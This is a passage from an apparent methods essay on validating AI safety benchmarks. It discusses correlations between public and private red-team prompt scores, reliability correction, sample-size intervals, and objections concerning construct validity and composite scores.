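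This design is close to the one Campbell and Fiske proposed, which measures every trait with every method. Desai and colleagues could only approximate it, because existing benchmarks don't vary concept and format independently. With four hazards, two scoring methods, and only the published and red-team prompts, each model gets 16 scores. The most informative correlations are between scores for the same hazard that differ in both prompt source and scoring method. These should be higher than the correlations between scores for different hazards that share a prompt source and scoring method. If public cybercrime scores correlate more strongly with public harassment scores than with private cybercrime scores, the source of the prompts matters more than the hazard.

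Models with deliberately weakened safeguards belong in a separate analysis. A few extremely unsafe models would produce a high correlation even if the two tests gave conflicting results for all the other models.

### What a correlation of 0.45 would mean

Suppose the public and private scores correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The standard correction for random error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

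0.45 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.69 ≈ 0.65.

This estimates the correlation the two tests would have without random error. If they measured the same property, that correlation would be close to 1. The estimate suggests that the tests overlap substantially but do not measure the same property.

The correction assumes that errors in one test are unrelated to errors in the other, and using the same judge for both can violate this assumption. If the judge marks long answers as harmful, models that write long answers will look unsafe on both tests. That raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. The bias won't show up as low reliability, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. This is the main reason to use a second scoring method.

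The number of models is a bigger problem. The table shows 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.45, calculated with Fisher's transformation, the usual method for ordinary correlations. The last column applies the same correction to the ends of each interval, assuming the reliabilities are known exactly.

| Independent models | Interval for the observed correlation | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
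| 18 | −0.02 to 0.76 | −0.03 to 1 (the limit) |
| 50 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.86 |

With 18 models, the result is compatible both with no relationship between the two tests and with the tests measuring exactly the same property. Adding prompts would help a little, but adding models helps much more. Doubling the number of private prompts should raise the private test's reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, but the expected observed correlation would rise only from 0.45 to about 0.50.

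These intervals are too narrow if the models are related. If one of a developer's three models does unusually well on both tests, the other two probably will too, so the three may provide closer to one piece of evidence for a correlation than three. If the 18 models come from six developers with three models each, and scores for models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each test, the panel provides roughly as much evidence about the correlation as nine independent models. The interval for the observed correlation then runs from about −0.31 to 0.86.

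Two tests can be highly correlated and still indicate different levels of risk, because correlation doesn't measure how close their scores are. A high correlation can also leave a lot of uncertainty about a single model. If the correlation is 0.9 and private failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a model with a predicted private rate of 15% could have an actual rate anywhere from 2% to 28%, so a regulator with a 10% limit would still need to run the private test. To estimate the risk in actual use, the regulator would also have to weight the results by how common each kind of request is, as Yu and colleagues did.

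### Objections

Critics can object that safety benchmarks have nothing to be validated against. Wallach and colleagues agree that abstract concepts have no universally accepted labels or scores. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but omits comparison with a validated standard, because none exists for the properties it examines.

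Safety, like anxiety, has no definitive measure against which to check a test. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity to deal with this problem in psychology. Several imperfect checks can together support a claim about what a test measures if they are likely to fail for different reasons. One check for a safety benchmark is whether it gives a worse score to a deliberately weakened model. Another is whether its scores predict the results of later expert attacks, which the benchmark's makers don't control. These checks can provide good support for a claim about resistance to attack. They provide much weaker support for a claim about catastrophic harm, which nobody can wait to observe, so developers should limit what they claim on the basis of such a benchmark.

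A second objection is that full validation takes too long when developers release new models every few months. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting researchers to adopt their framework will take a lot of work, but reply that any other improvement would too. Their reply doesn't help testers who have to finish within a week.

Most of the work of validating a benchmark concerns the benchmark itself and doesn't have to be repeated for every model. The definition, the choice of prompts and the experiments with weakened models can serve for many releases. For a new model, the tester may only need to have experts label a sample of its responses, compare its scores on published and hidden prompts, and check that the test isn't saturated. Predictive evidence will always come from older models, so the tester has to judge whether the new one is similar enough for that evidence to apply.

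An organization can also make a decision before the evidence is complete. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. For example, a bank might accept a chatbot only if its failure rate is at most 5%. If the true rate could be between 6% and 20%, the bank can reject the chatbot today. If it could be between 2% and 20%, the bank needs more evidence or a cautious trial with few customers.

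The third objection is that a useful score needn't measure a single construct. This is correct, as the APGAR score shows. A builder who openly presents a score as a composite can therefore skip the requirement that its items share one dimension. But the other steps become more important, especially choosing the content and testing what the score predicts, because the builder has to justify which hazards to include and how to weight them.

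A composite score can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular user. Gautam and colleagues compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis had the higher average score at every size, but it had more critical failures on the scenarios about language at three of the four sizes. The differences in failures were only two to four percentage points and could be noise, but an agency that cared mainly about those scenarios would want to investigate them before choosing Borealis. The agency could see these differences only because Gautam and colleagues published the results for each category.
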